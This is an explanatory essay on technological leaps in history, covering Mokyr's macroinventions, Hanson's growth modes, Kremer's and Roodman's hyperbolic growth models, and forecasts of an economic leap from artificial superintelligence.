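# Technological leaps in history and the prospect of a leap from artificial superintelligence

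## What counts as a technological leap

A technological leap is a change in technology, or in the rate at which technology grows, that is large and fast compared with what came before. Historians most often apply the idea to the start of farming, some 12,000 years ago, and to the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Some prehistorians add the much earlier emergence of modern humans. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, economists and AI researchers have argued that another leap could follow from superintelligence, meaning an artificial system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Writers use "leap" for at least three kinds of change, and whether the earlier cases are any guide to a leap from superintelligence depends on which kind they were.

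### Better machines, faster growth, different lives

In its narrowest sense a leap is a jump in the performance of one technology. Printing is the stock example. A scribe needed months or years to copy a book by hand, while a workshop with Gutenberg's press, which dates from about 1440, could produce one in hours, according to Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*. (That is generous to the printers, since somebody had to set the type first.)

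Economists usually mean a lasting rise in the growth rate of the whole economy, which is a more demanding standard. Printing does not meet it. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the background paper that Kerstin Enflo and John Hassler edited for that year's Nobel prize in economics, charts income per person in Sweden and Britain from 1300 to 1700. The heavy plough, the windmill, the printing press and Newton's laws of motion are marked along the line, which barely rises. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the prize, notes in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* (2020) that the press put scribes and copyists out of work, but that innovation before the Industrial Revolution made little difference to the very low growth rates of the time. Over the past two centuries, by contrast, income per person in Sweden and Britain has grown by around 1.5 per cent a year,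 which compounds to roughly a twentyfold increase.

In a third sense, a leap is a change in where people settle, what work they do, how many of them there are and who rules them. It need not make anyone richer. If farmers grow more food and the extra feeds more people, income per person stays flat through one of the largest upheavals in human history. Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, would rise with the population. Whether an event looks like a leap can therefore depend on the measure used.

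These changes also happen at different times. The first practical steam engine dates from 1712, and sustained growth in Britain began about a century later. According to a passage on the Dynamist Blog, few scholars now think that the Industrial Revolution abruptly raised the rate of sustained growth, because most of its effects on income came slowly. A record score on an AI test is therefore evidence of a jump in one technology's performance, but not of a jump in the growth rate.

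### Saltation, and what Mokyr took from biology

Biologists call a leap a "saltation", from the Latin *saltus*. In the strict sense it means a large mutational change from one generation to the next, big enough in the extreme case to found a new species in a single step. Leibniz and Linnaeus both used an old maxim of natural philosophy that nature makes no jumps, and Darwin's account of natural selection in 1859 rested on the same principle. Saltation came back into favour around 1900 with early geneticists such as Hugo de Vries and William Bateson. In 1940 Richard Goldschmidt proposed its boldest version, the "hopeful monster", a mutant so unlike its parents that it might start a new lineage. By then population genetics was showing how small differences could add up to large ones, and most biologists gave the idea up. They still recognise particular cases, such as the many plants in which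 an accidental multiplication of the chromosomes can reproductively isolate offspring from the parent species within one generation.

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed a different idea, punctuated equilibrium. They argued that species stay much the same for long periods and then change in bursts that are short only on the geological scale. A burst can last tens of thousands of years, with each generation closely resembling the one before it.

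Mokyr (1990) brought this vocabulary into the history of technology with *Punctuated equilibria and technological progress*, whose title borrows the palaeontologists' term. In *The Lever of Riches*, published the same year, he divided inventions into macroinventions and microinventions. A macroinvention is a radically new idea without clear precedent, such as the mechanical clock or the hot-air balloon. A microinvention is a small step that improves, adapts or lowers the cost of an existing technique. Mokyr argues that microinventions account for most productivity gains but run into diminishing returns unless an occasional macroinvention creates new possibilities. In a passage that Crawford (2023) reproduces, he compares macroinventions with the origin of species. Genetics explains variation within a population but contributes little to explaining how new species arise. Similarly, economics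 explains why firms use a variety of techniques but "has difficulty explaining macroinventions".

A macroinvention is defined by the novelty of its idea, whatever its effect on the economy. The balloon qualifies, though it hardly changed anyone's income. A macroinvention is therefore a leap in the narrow sense, whether or not economic growth follows.

Mokyr (2000), in *Natural History and Economic History*, also limits the comparison with biology, calling the likening of artefacts to animals "inherently foolish and unproductive". He argues that techniques evolve, rather than artefacts. A technique is a set of instructions for making or doing something, and a society's stock of useful knowledge plays roughly the part of the gene pool. Having the knowledge does not guarantee that a society will develop the technique. The wheelbarrow, for example, reached Europe only in the middle of the twelfth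 century, apparently because nobody there had thought of it, and then spread very quickly.

Technological change differs from biological evolution in other ways too. Mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, while engineers search in a particular direction. A new technique can have more than two parents. A technique that works can also enlarge the knowledge behind it, which an organism cannot do to its own genes. Mokyr's example is aspirin, which a German chemist discovered more or less by accident in 1897 without knowing why it worked. Researchers trying to explain it were eventually led to the body's prostaglandins. Some years later Mokyr (2018) described himself as "wary of shoehorning" economic facts into another discipline's framework, and called some of his own earlier attempts reckless. Applied to technology, then, saltation is a useful description of the size and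 speed of a change, but it does not explain the causes.

### The three transitions

The oldest fossils that researchers commonly assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. New kinds of tools and regionally distinct cultures become noticeable much later, between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, and prehistorians disagree about which date marks the transition. By about 15,000 years ago people lived on every continent except Antarctica, though they probably numbered only a few million.

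Farming began around 12,000 years ago in south-west Asia, and people in several other regions developed it independently over the following millennia. The human population grew from a few million to about one billion by 1800, but living standards for most people changed little from one generation to the next.

The usual dates for the Industrial Revolution in Britain are 1760 to 1840. Since then, world population has passed eight billion, and income per person in many industrialised countries has kept growing by almost two per cent a year. According to *From stagnation to sustained growth*, that is enough to double a person's income over a working life.

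Each transition took far less time than the one before it, and the gaps between transitions shrank from hundreds of thousands of years to about twelve thousand. This is largely why some forecasters expect another transition. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, treats hunting, farming and industry as successive growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate.

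### Doubling times and two kinds of growth

Comparisons across such different periods usually use the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its present growth rate. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows by 1.5 per cent in about 47.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time stays the same however large the total becomes. Keeping the rate constant can take more and more work. In an example from the economist Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?*, each step of technological progress takes twice as much work as the last, but the number of inventors doubles every century, so civilisation climbs one step per century indefinitely. If population growth increases to 1.4 per cent a year, the number of inventors doubles every 50 years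 and the pace rises to two steps a century. If the population stops growing, the pace halves with every step.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the economy. One equation describes both exponential and hyperbolic growth, with an economy of size *y* growing each year by *a* times *y* to the power 1 + *b*. When *b* is zero, the growth is exponential. When *b* is above zero, the growth is hyperbolic, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table compares two imaginary economies that start at size 1 and take a century to double for the first time. One grows exponentially, and the other grows hyperbolically with *b* equal to 1.

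| Size | Exponential: year reached | Growth rate per year | Hyperbolic: year reached | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.7% | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.7% | 150 | 2% |
| 8 | 300 | 0.7% | 175 | 4% |
| 16 | 400 | 0.7% | 187.5 | 8% |
| 32 | 500 | 0.7% | 193.75 | 16% |
| Infinite | never | – | 200 | – |

No real economy reaches the infinite value in the last row, so the formula must stop being true at some point before year 200.

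An exponential economy's growth rate rises only if something breaks the old pattern and sets a new rate, whereas a hyperbolic economy's growth rate rises all the time. Someone living in the hyperbolic economy at year 190 would see it at twenty times its original size and growing at 10 per cent a year. They might well conclude that a revolution had occurred, although the rule governing its growth had not changed since year 0.

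### The argument for a leap from AI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published a short argument that still underlies most discussion of the subject. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

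He was wrong about the date, but that does not by itself count against his reasoning. The weaker point is the step from "better machines" to "explosion". If each round of improvement allows a further gain only half as large, the gains never total more than twice the first. An explosion requires the returns on cognitive reinvestment (using intelligence to improve intelligence) to hold up from one round to the next. Whether they do is partly an empirical question.

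Good's argument does not rely on history. The historical analogy gives a separate reason to think a leap is possible, which is that growth has sped up enormously before and so could do so again. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the analogy to define "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

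The definition concerns effects and leaves open what kind of system produces them. A collection of narrow systems could be transformative without being superintelligent, and a superintelligence that nobody used would not be transformative. The definition is also ambiguous in the same way as "leap", since "comparable" might refer to growth or to ways of life. If it refers to growth, the definition can be very hard to meet. A tenfold rise in the growth rate, from 1.5 to 15 per cent a year, would cut the doubling time from 47 years to about five.

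Fang and colleagues draw the same parallel more loosely. They argue that farming freed people from food scarcity, machines freed them from much physical drudgery, and AI is now freeing them from routine mental work. They also offer a formal test, based on a model in which cognitive output depends on human mental capacity, accessible knowledge and effort, and AI multiplies capacity and effort. A revolution has occurred once the combined effect on marginal productivity, the extra output from a little more capacity or effort, passes some threshold. They do not say what the threshold is, so the test cannot yet settle any actual case. A more serious problem is that the model describes a one-off rise in the level of output. Output could jump fourfold and then grow no faster than before, which would be an enormous change but would not repeat the rise in growth rates after 1800.

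Some AI developers say that the leap has already begun. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff was under way. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which technological growth accelerates beyond human control. In July 2026 Altman said "we are now in the singularity", but described it as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year. Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. Altman's version is also hard to reconcile with a leap in growth, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A doubling time that shortened and stayed short would be evidence of such a leap.

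Even if a new acceleration were clear, its cause would be disputed, as the causes of earlier ones are. Explanations differ over whether minds, societies or material conditions changed first. Mokyr holds that people today live better than in the eleventh century mainly because they collectively know more, and he sees little evidence that they are any cleverer. Others argue that a change in the brain caused at least the first transition, in which case machines with more cognitive capacity seem the natural source of the next. If the decisive factor was cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and adds to, then one brilliant machine may matter less than how many minds there are and how well they share what they find. If earlier leaps had to wait for a suitable climate, cheap energy or tolerant institutions, a leap from AI may be delayed by the need for power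 stations, laboratories and laws.

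## History as a sequence of faster growth modes

Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of the size of the world economy over two million years, without assuming what caused the great transitions. He then worked out how much faster each period grew than the one before. If the next change were about as large as the earlier ones, he estimated, the world economy would double every week or two. At recent growth rates, doubling takes twenty years or more.

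In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an online message of a few lines, Hanson suggested that the economy might move within about 50 years to a growth mode with a doubling time of one month to four years. He gave the full argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised several times in 2000. Some numbers changed between versions, and those here come from the May 2000 version unless otherwise dated.

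### Two million years of world product

Because living standards changed little before industrialization, population is a fair stand-in for output until the last century or two. Since then wealth has grown faster than population, so Hanson wanted a measure of total output. According to Open Philanthropy, he was the first to use one over such a long span.

Hanson took the series from the economic historian Brad De Long. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, describes De Long's series as combining long-run population estimates with Angus Maddison's figures for income per person in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. For earlier periods, De Long assumed a simple relation between population growth and output per person. Hanson kept the series from 10,000 BC onwards. He replaced the older entries,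 which came from one author's speculations of forty years before, with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points, in units of one person living at subsistence.

Nearly the whole hunting period therefore rests on two population figures. From the first to the second, the population doubles 5.6 times in 1.25 million years, or about once every 220,000 years, which is almost exactly the doubling time that Hanson's curve gives for hunting. The anthropologists he relied on had said only that they could not reject exponential growth over this period, which is a much weaker claim than saying that growth was exponential.

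### Adding the modes together

Hanson's first model treats world product as a sum of several exponential terms, as if separate economies grew side by side without affecting one another. A fast-growing term can start so small that it has no noticeable effect for a long time, then overtake everything else. With four terms, the model had an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

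Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, observes that the sum, taken literally, places the seeds of every later revolution among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. At some point in the fifteenth century, a term that doubles every 15 years and became the largest part of the world economy in 1903 would have been smaller than one person's subsistence. Another of the four terms, which doubles every 58 years, does not match any obvious period of history. Hanson thought it was there only to make the arrival of industry more gradual than a plain sum allows.

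His second model sets the abruptness of each transition directly. It combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* by a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

total = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, the total is the sum of the two modes. When *a* is very large, the total equals whichever mode is larger, so the new one takes over abruptly. When *a* is close to zero, the changeover is very slow. Hanson reads a value above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaced the old, and a value below 1 as a sign that each helped the other.

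The best fit gave values of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson found both plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry, and industrial techniques were often useful on the farm. He preferred the version with three modes, which had an average error of 1.7 per cent.

| Model (May 2000) | Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Halvings of the doubling time since the previous mode | Doublings of world product |
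|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 (of brain size) |
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | AD 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | AD 1903 | 1.9 | over 6.3 |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 |
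| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 | over 9.2 |

The first row shows the growth in the size of the largest animal brains. Hanson added it because he thought a human economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain, though he conceded that brain size does not translate very directly into world product. The figure for hunting is the least stable. In the March 2000 table, which Finney (2000) quoted in a mailing-list reply, the doubling time for hunting was 130,000 years, while the figures for farming and industry were almost the same as in May.

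### Why a faster mode might have to wait

If the world economy can double every 6.3 years, a theory of growth modes has to explain why it did not do so in Roman times. The simplest explanation Hanson found in the existing literature is that a growth mode may not work until the economy is large enough, dense enough or technically advanced enough. In a variant, people discover new modes by chance, and a larger economy gives them more chances. In both versions, a transition comes after a certain amount of growth rather than a certain number of years. Hanson needed that premise to estimate when the next transition would come.

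Hanson also looked for what had set industry apart by searching for something that, before the economy sped up, was already growing at the pace the economy later reached. Scientific journals looked promising because their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. He inferred, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode depends on networks of specialists who exchange written knowledge on a subject wherever they live. Under farming, new methods had spread mainly as seeds and tools passed from place to place.

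The match is loose. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so one could choose a measure to fit a range of results. But if Hanson is right, the largest acceleration on record came from a change in how people shared knowledge and didn't require anyone to become smarter.

### From six years to two weeks

In the CES version, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 150 from animal brains to hunting, 250 from hunting to farming, and 145 from farming to industry (the 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 halvings in the table). Hanson extrapolates to the next mode by dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each factor in turn. This gives three sample doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

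Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on which version he used. The plain sum splits the arrival of industry into two smaller steps, and the same procedure then gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The shortest is less than three weeks, and the longest means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which several countries have approached in exceptional years.

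To show what a transition might look like, he assumed a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, a changeover as gradual as the industrial one, and a first visible effect in 2041. In that year the growth rate would rise by 6 per cent, for example from 4 per cent to 4.24 per cent. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from 2 million BC to 2040. People in 2040 would have had almost no warning from the growth figures.

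He grew more careful about the claim as he revised it. In May he wrote that the world "will likely see" such a change within a century. A later version of the paper, which Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, has "could see" instead. In his abstract of December 2000, Hanson wrote only "weakly suggests", although he now described the doubling time as "measured in days".

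The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider public in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he repeats the two-week figure. He uses the idea to question the assumption that growth must continue at its familiar pace. He notes that his case for a machine intelligence revolution does not depend on fitting curves to past growth. Most of the book's argument would therefore hold even if Hanson's model failed.

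### The model's record

Hanson had only two transitions in world product to work from, or three if animal brains count. These are too few to show whether a factor of about 150 is a regularity or a coincidence. Karnofsky sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but he accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

Hanson's first estimates of when the next growth mode would begin, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he published them. They assumed that the industrial mode would end after as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming had brought. He explained that industry had already brought more doublings than either earlier mode, and he offered a second method, which measures the growth of each mode's own term while that term was the largest. This method gave 2067 and 2075, or 2120 by comparison with animal brains.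 Its dates had not yet passed, but nothing else in the data supports choosing it over the first.

Hanson also asked what his models would have forecast in 1900. World product grew by a factor of 37 over the following century. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the plain sum forecast a factor of 35. The CES version, which yields the two-week forecast, did worse. It forecast a factor of 22, mainly because it put the industrial crossover at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its industrial doubling time was still almost the same as with the full data, 6.4 years against 6.3, and Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.

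Recent growth figures allow a further test. In the CES version, the industrial contribution overtakes the farming one in 2020, when the formula's growth rate is midway between the two modes' own rates of roughly 0.08 and 11 per cent a year. Growth should therefore be about 5.5 per cent in 2020 and rise to about 5.7 per cent in 2026. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at 3.5 per cent for 2025 and forecasts 3.1 per cent for 2026 and 3.4 per cent for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). War and expensive oil account for some of the weakness in 2026, but growth in 2025 was also well below the formula's rate. The IMF's latest upgrade raised its 2026 forecast by a tenth of a percentage point, and it credits most of the upgrade to investment in AI infrastructure.

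In his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson still held that the industrial transition was unfinished and that the economy's doubling time was slowly falling toward about six years. The doubling time has lengthened instead. One likely reason the formula fits poorly is that countries industrialised at different times, so the world total mixes economies at every stage, and a single smooth formula can only treat the mixture as one very long transition.

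If the true industrial doubling time is 20 years, industry grew only about 45 times faster than farming, and the same procedure gives a next doubling time of between four weeks and five months. The two-week figure is therefore sensitive to the estimate for industry, but a repeat of any past transition, even the smallest, would still be an upheaval.

The gap between 1.8 and 10 per cent overstates how much better Hanson's models do than the hyperbola. Each of his models has eight adjustable numbers, against three for a simple hyperbola, so they should fit better even if history had no separate modes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in the discussion under Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an essay on the evidence for continuous acceleration. He added that three exponentials fit "terribly" after 1500, the period with the best data.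 He conceded that the slow growth of recent decades is awkward for continuous acceleration too. Garfinkel, who is more sympathetic to distinct phases, replied that a phase change spreading unevenly round the world need not look like a sum of exponentials, and that population figures for much of the world remain guesswork even after 1500.

Hanson tried to test the model against prehistory in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that the model leaves no room for a separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, and he cited archaeological reports of a more gradual change. He now expected growth to have risen smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, much as it rose between 1600 and 1900. This is hard to reconcile with his own paper, where the arrival of farming is the sharp transition and most of the rise in growth takes only about two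 thousand years. One reader asked him to declare his tests before seeing the data. Another complained that a change "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction, because most people who heard it would die before it could be checked.

### Why Hanson expects the whole economy to speed up

Many things grow faster than the economy for a while, but Hanson argues that nearly all of them slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so thoroughly that total growth rises to match its own. A new growth mode would therefore begin as a small, fast-growing sector, too small to noticeably affect total growth. In Christiano's round-number example, an automated sector that doubles every year or two adds about five percentage points to world growth once it makes up a tenth of output, and ten points a year or two later.

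In 2000, Hanson saw computer hardware as a candidate for the next growth mode because its performance had been doubling every one to two years for decades. He cited forecasts that machines would replace most human labour once a desktop computer matched the raw computing power of a brain, in about the mid-2020s. World economic growth has not accelerated with hardware performance. By Hanson's account, fast-growing processes usually don't speed up the whole economy, so a rapid rise in computing or AI spending is weak evidence of a new mode until total output also grows faster.

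His work on what might cause such a mode suggests slower growth than the extrapolation does. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that explosive growth requires a technology that greatly raises the return on investment, and that historical trends alone would take roughly another century and a half to produce such growth. In a model of an economy with machine intelligence, which a reader quotes on Overcoming Bias, growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year and output doubles every 18 months. That would be by far the fastest sustained growth in history, but some forty times slower than a doubling every two weeks.

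Hanson thinks most innovations are small and come from many places, so an AI project that cut itself off from other people's ideas, parts and customers would fall behind those that traded. He therefore does not expect the acceleration to come from one system that improves itself until it outgrows everybody else, an outcome Eliezer Yudkowsky defended in a 2008 debate with him. The industrial transition fits Hanson's view, since Britain industrialised first and became rich but never produced most of the world's output. The first transition in his table fits much less well, because the gains from the human brain went to only one lineage of apes.

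### Faster modes without end

Hanson projected only one more mode, but Roodman, an economist who was then at Open Philanthropy, argues that the same reasoning implies further modes after it. If each step shortens the doubling time by a factor of 150, it falls from 6.3 years to about 15 days, then two and a half hours, then one minute. If each mode lasts for nine doublings, the 15-day mode takes about four and a half months, the next takes less than a day, and all the remaining ones together take about nine minutes. Roodman said in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that "we're back to predicting a singularity", because an endless series of doublings would fit into a finite time, as in hyperbolic growth.

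When Hanson announced a revision of the paper in March 2000, under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he wrote that it basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century. But he thought an infinite series of modes was unreasonable, because growth would reach physical limits first. Even a modest new mode, with a doubling time of two years, would double twenty times in forty years, more than any mode so far. He thought the limits would then be a few decades away at most.

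Roodman also objects that Hanson did not test statistically whether his curves fit better than the alternatives, and that nobody has produced a simple theory, written as equations for how an economy changes from moment to moment, that generates growth in episodes. Without such a theory, the model does not explain what sets off a transition, so it cannot be used to tell whether another is coming. Roodman still finds it quite plausible that growth has accelerated in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

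## History as one accelerating feedback loop

Continuously accelerating growth has a simple explanation, which growth in separate episodes may lack. More people have more ideas, the resulting better techniques feed more people, and the larger population has ideas even faster. On this view, the rise of farming and industry belongs to a single growth curve that has been steepening since the Stone Age, and neither needs a special cause.

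Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, all electrical engineers, published such a curve in 1960. They started from the fact that exponential growth requires no contact between the members of a population. If two separate colonies of bacteria each double every hour, their combined population does too. People, however, copy one another's inventions, so their growth rate can depend on how many of them there are. The curve that fitted two thousand years of population estimates reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date the three presumably chose as a joke. Five weeks before that date, world population is a little over eight billion. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and then fell by half (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

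### Kremer's model

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer turned the idea into an economic model and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. The model assumes that an invention such as the plough takes the same effort to create however many people use it. Additional people can use it without leaving less for others, and some of them will invent something themselves.

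Kremer begins with a formula for output. If the amount of land never changes, then

output = *A* × *p*^α

where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, each extra person adds less than the one before, since they all share the same land. Income per person falls as population rises, unless technology improves.

The next assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Income therefore always returns to that level, and better technology ultimately leads to a larger population. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology first raises everyone's income by 1 per cent. Each 1 per cent rise in population then lowers income by a third of 1 per cent, so population grows by 3 per cent before income is back where it started.

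Finally, Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and the growth rate of technology is *g* × *p*, where *g* measures how inventive the average person is. Putting the pieces together gives

growth rate of population = *g* × *p* / (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population itself, so the population grows hyperbolically, with each doubling taking half as long as the last.

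Inventions spread between countries, so the model does not imply that populous countries should be richer. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented by at least as many. The model also does not assume that hardship drives invention. The economist Ester Boserup had argued that people adopt new techniques when the old ones can no longer feed the population. Kremer objects that people should then have put less effort into inventing as incomes rose, whereas income and the pace of invention have mostly risen together.

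To test the model, he compared the size of the world's population at 37 dates with its growth rate over the years that followed. Growth was below 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04 per cent from then until AD 1, about 0.07 per cent from AD 1 to 1600, and 2 per cent in the 1960s. On the best-fitting straight line, growth rises by about half a percentage point for every extra billion people and is close to zero at zero population, as the model predicts. He found similar results with three other sets of population estimates, and for Europe, China and India separately.

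The early figures are rough guesses, and Ben Garfinkel doubts that they are reliable enough to support this conclusion. Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the pattern. If the estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He acknowledges that errors consistently in one direction would be more serious.

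He also considered whether technology might accelerate regardless of population size, because each invention makes the next easier. This would match the population record only if doubling the level of technology made it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything close to that much.

The evidence that the Industrial Revolution was just part of the accelerating curve is weaker. A statistical test on all the data finds no break at 1800, but it can find one when Kremer stops the data at 1960, before population growth began to slow. He thinks it plausible that people became more inventive around 1800, or that a group of related inventions became possible together. Either would be a leap beyond what the feedback loop alone would produce.

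### Regions separated by the rising sea

World population gives only one history to test, so Kremer also compared five inhabited regions. They lost almost all contact with one another at the end of the Ice Age, when melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges. If all five began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger regions had more people and should have progressed faster.

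By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, and then mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania came next. Its people had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the population died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

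Four regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so the chance that their ranking by technology would match their ranking by land area by luck is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island as a fifth region. Kremer also used his formula to predict each region's population density, assuming that every region started with 0.031 people per square kilometre in 10,000 BC.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's formula |
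|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – |

The formula correctly gives almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania and a great deal in the Old World, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of what it should be. It also requires people to be about six times as inventive as the world population data imply. The match for the Old World is very sensitive to the level of inventiveness Kremer assumed. If that level were even 1 per cent higher, the formula would give the Old World an infinite population before 1500.

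The ranking is better evidence than the densities. It supports the claim that larger groups of people in contact with one another accumulate more technology. But a large continent also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and five regions are too few to separate the two effects.

### Roodman's version, with random shocks

Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product, which he considers a better measure than population of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BC with four million people living on $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), or $1.6 billion altogether, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Without the random shocks, the central part of his model is

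growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is gross world product and *s* is a constant. Growth is hyperbolic when *B* is above zero. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so zero is far outside the plausible range if the model is right.

With *B* at 0.55, an economy growing at 3 per cent a year will be growing at 4.4 per cent once its output has doubled, because each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The first doubling takes 19 years, the second 13 and the third 9. After six doublings, about 54 years from the start, output is 64 times as large and growing at nearly 30 per cent a year. All the remaining doublings fit into the next six years, because output reaches infinity after 1/(*B* × the starting growth rate) years, which is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61.

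A plague or a lucky invention can change the course of history, so Roodman added a random shock to the model at every instant, using mathematics that economists developed to price financial options. The effects of a shock last, because an early setback leaves the economy smaller and a smaller economy grows more slowly. He then used the fitted model to generate alternative histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BC. Growth had exploded by 3000 BC in one of the first twenty, but still had not exploded by AD 5000 in others. The median date of the explosion was AD 1527.

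The actual record mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these imaginary histories. When the model starts instead from the size of the economy in 2019, the median date at which the economy becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the probability that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. These figures allow for random events and imprecision in fitting the model, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form, which is surely the larger uncertainty.

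The date of 2047 is also much earlier than a growth rate of 3 per cent would suggest. Without the shocks, an economy that is 28 years from infinity with *B* at 0.55 should be growing at about 6.5 per cent a year. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7 per cent a year. Roodman's formula calculates growth from the size of the economy, without separately using its recent growth rate. Starting from 3 per cent growth in 2026, the same value of *B* gives a date around 2087.

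Roodman looked for such misfits himself. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and used it to predict the size of the economy in 1820. The actual figure was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time fitting the model to all the earlier data, the actual figures were again above the 90th percentile. The four figures since 1990 were all low in the simulated range. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implies. The best statistical version of the single-loop view is therefore compatible with a separate industrial leap, even though farming and industry look like small ripples when he plots the whole series on suitably stretched axes.

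Others have reported closer fits. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in world population and output between AD 1 and 1973. But that period ends soon after population growth peaked, so it leaves out most of the years that fit the theory worst.

### What the infinity means

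The formula must fail before output becomes infinite, but it may still be useful when output is lower. Roodman compares it to the equations of classical physics, which work well at everyday speeds but fail near the speed of light, where effects they leave out become important.

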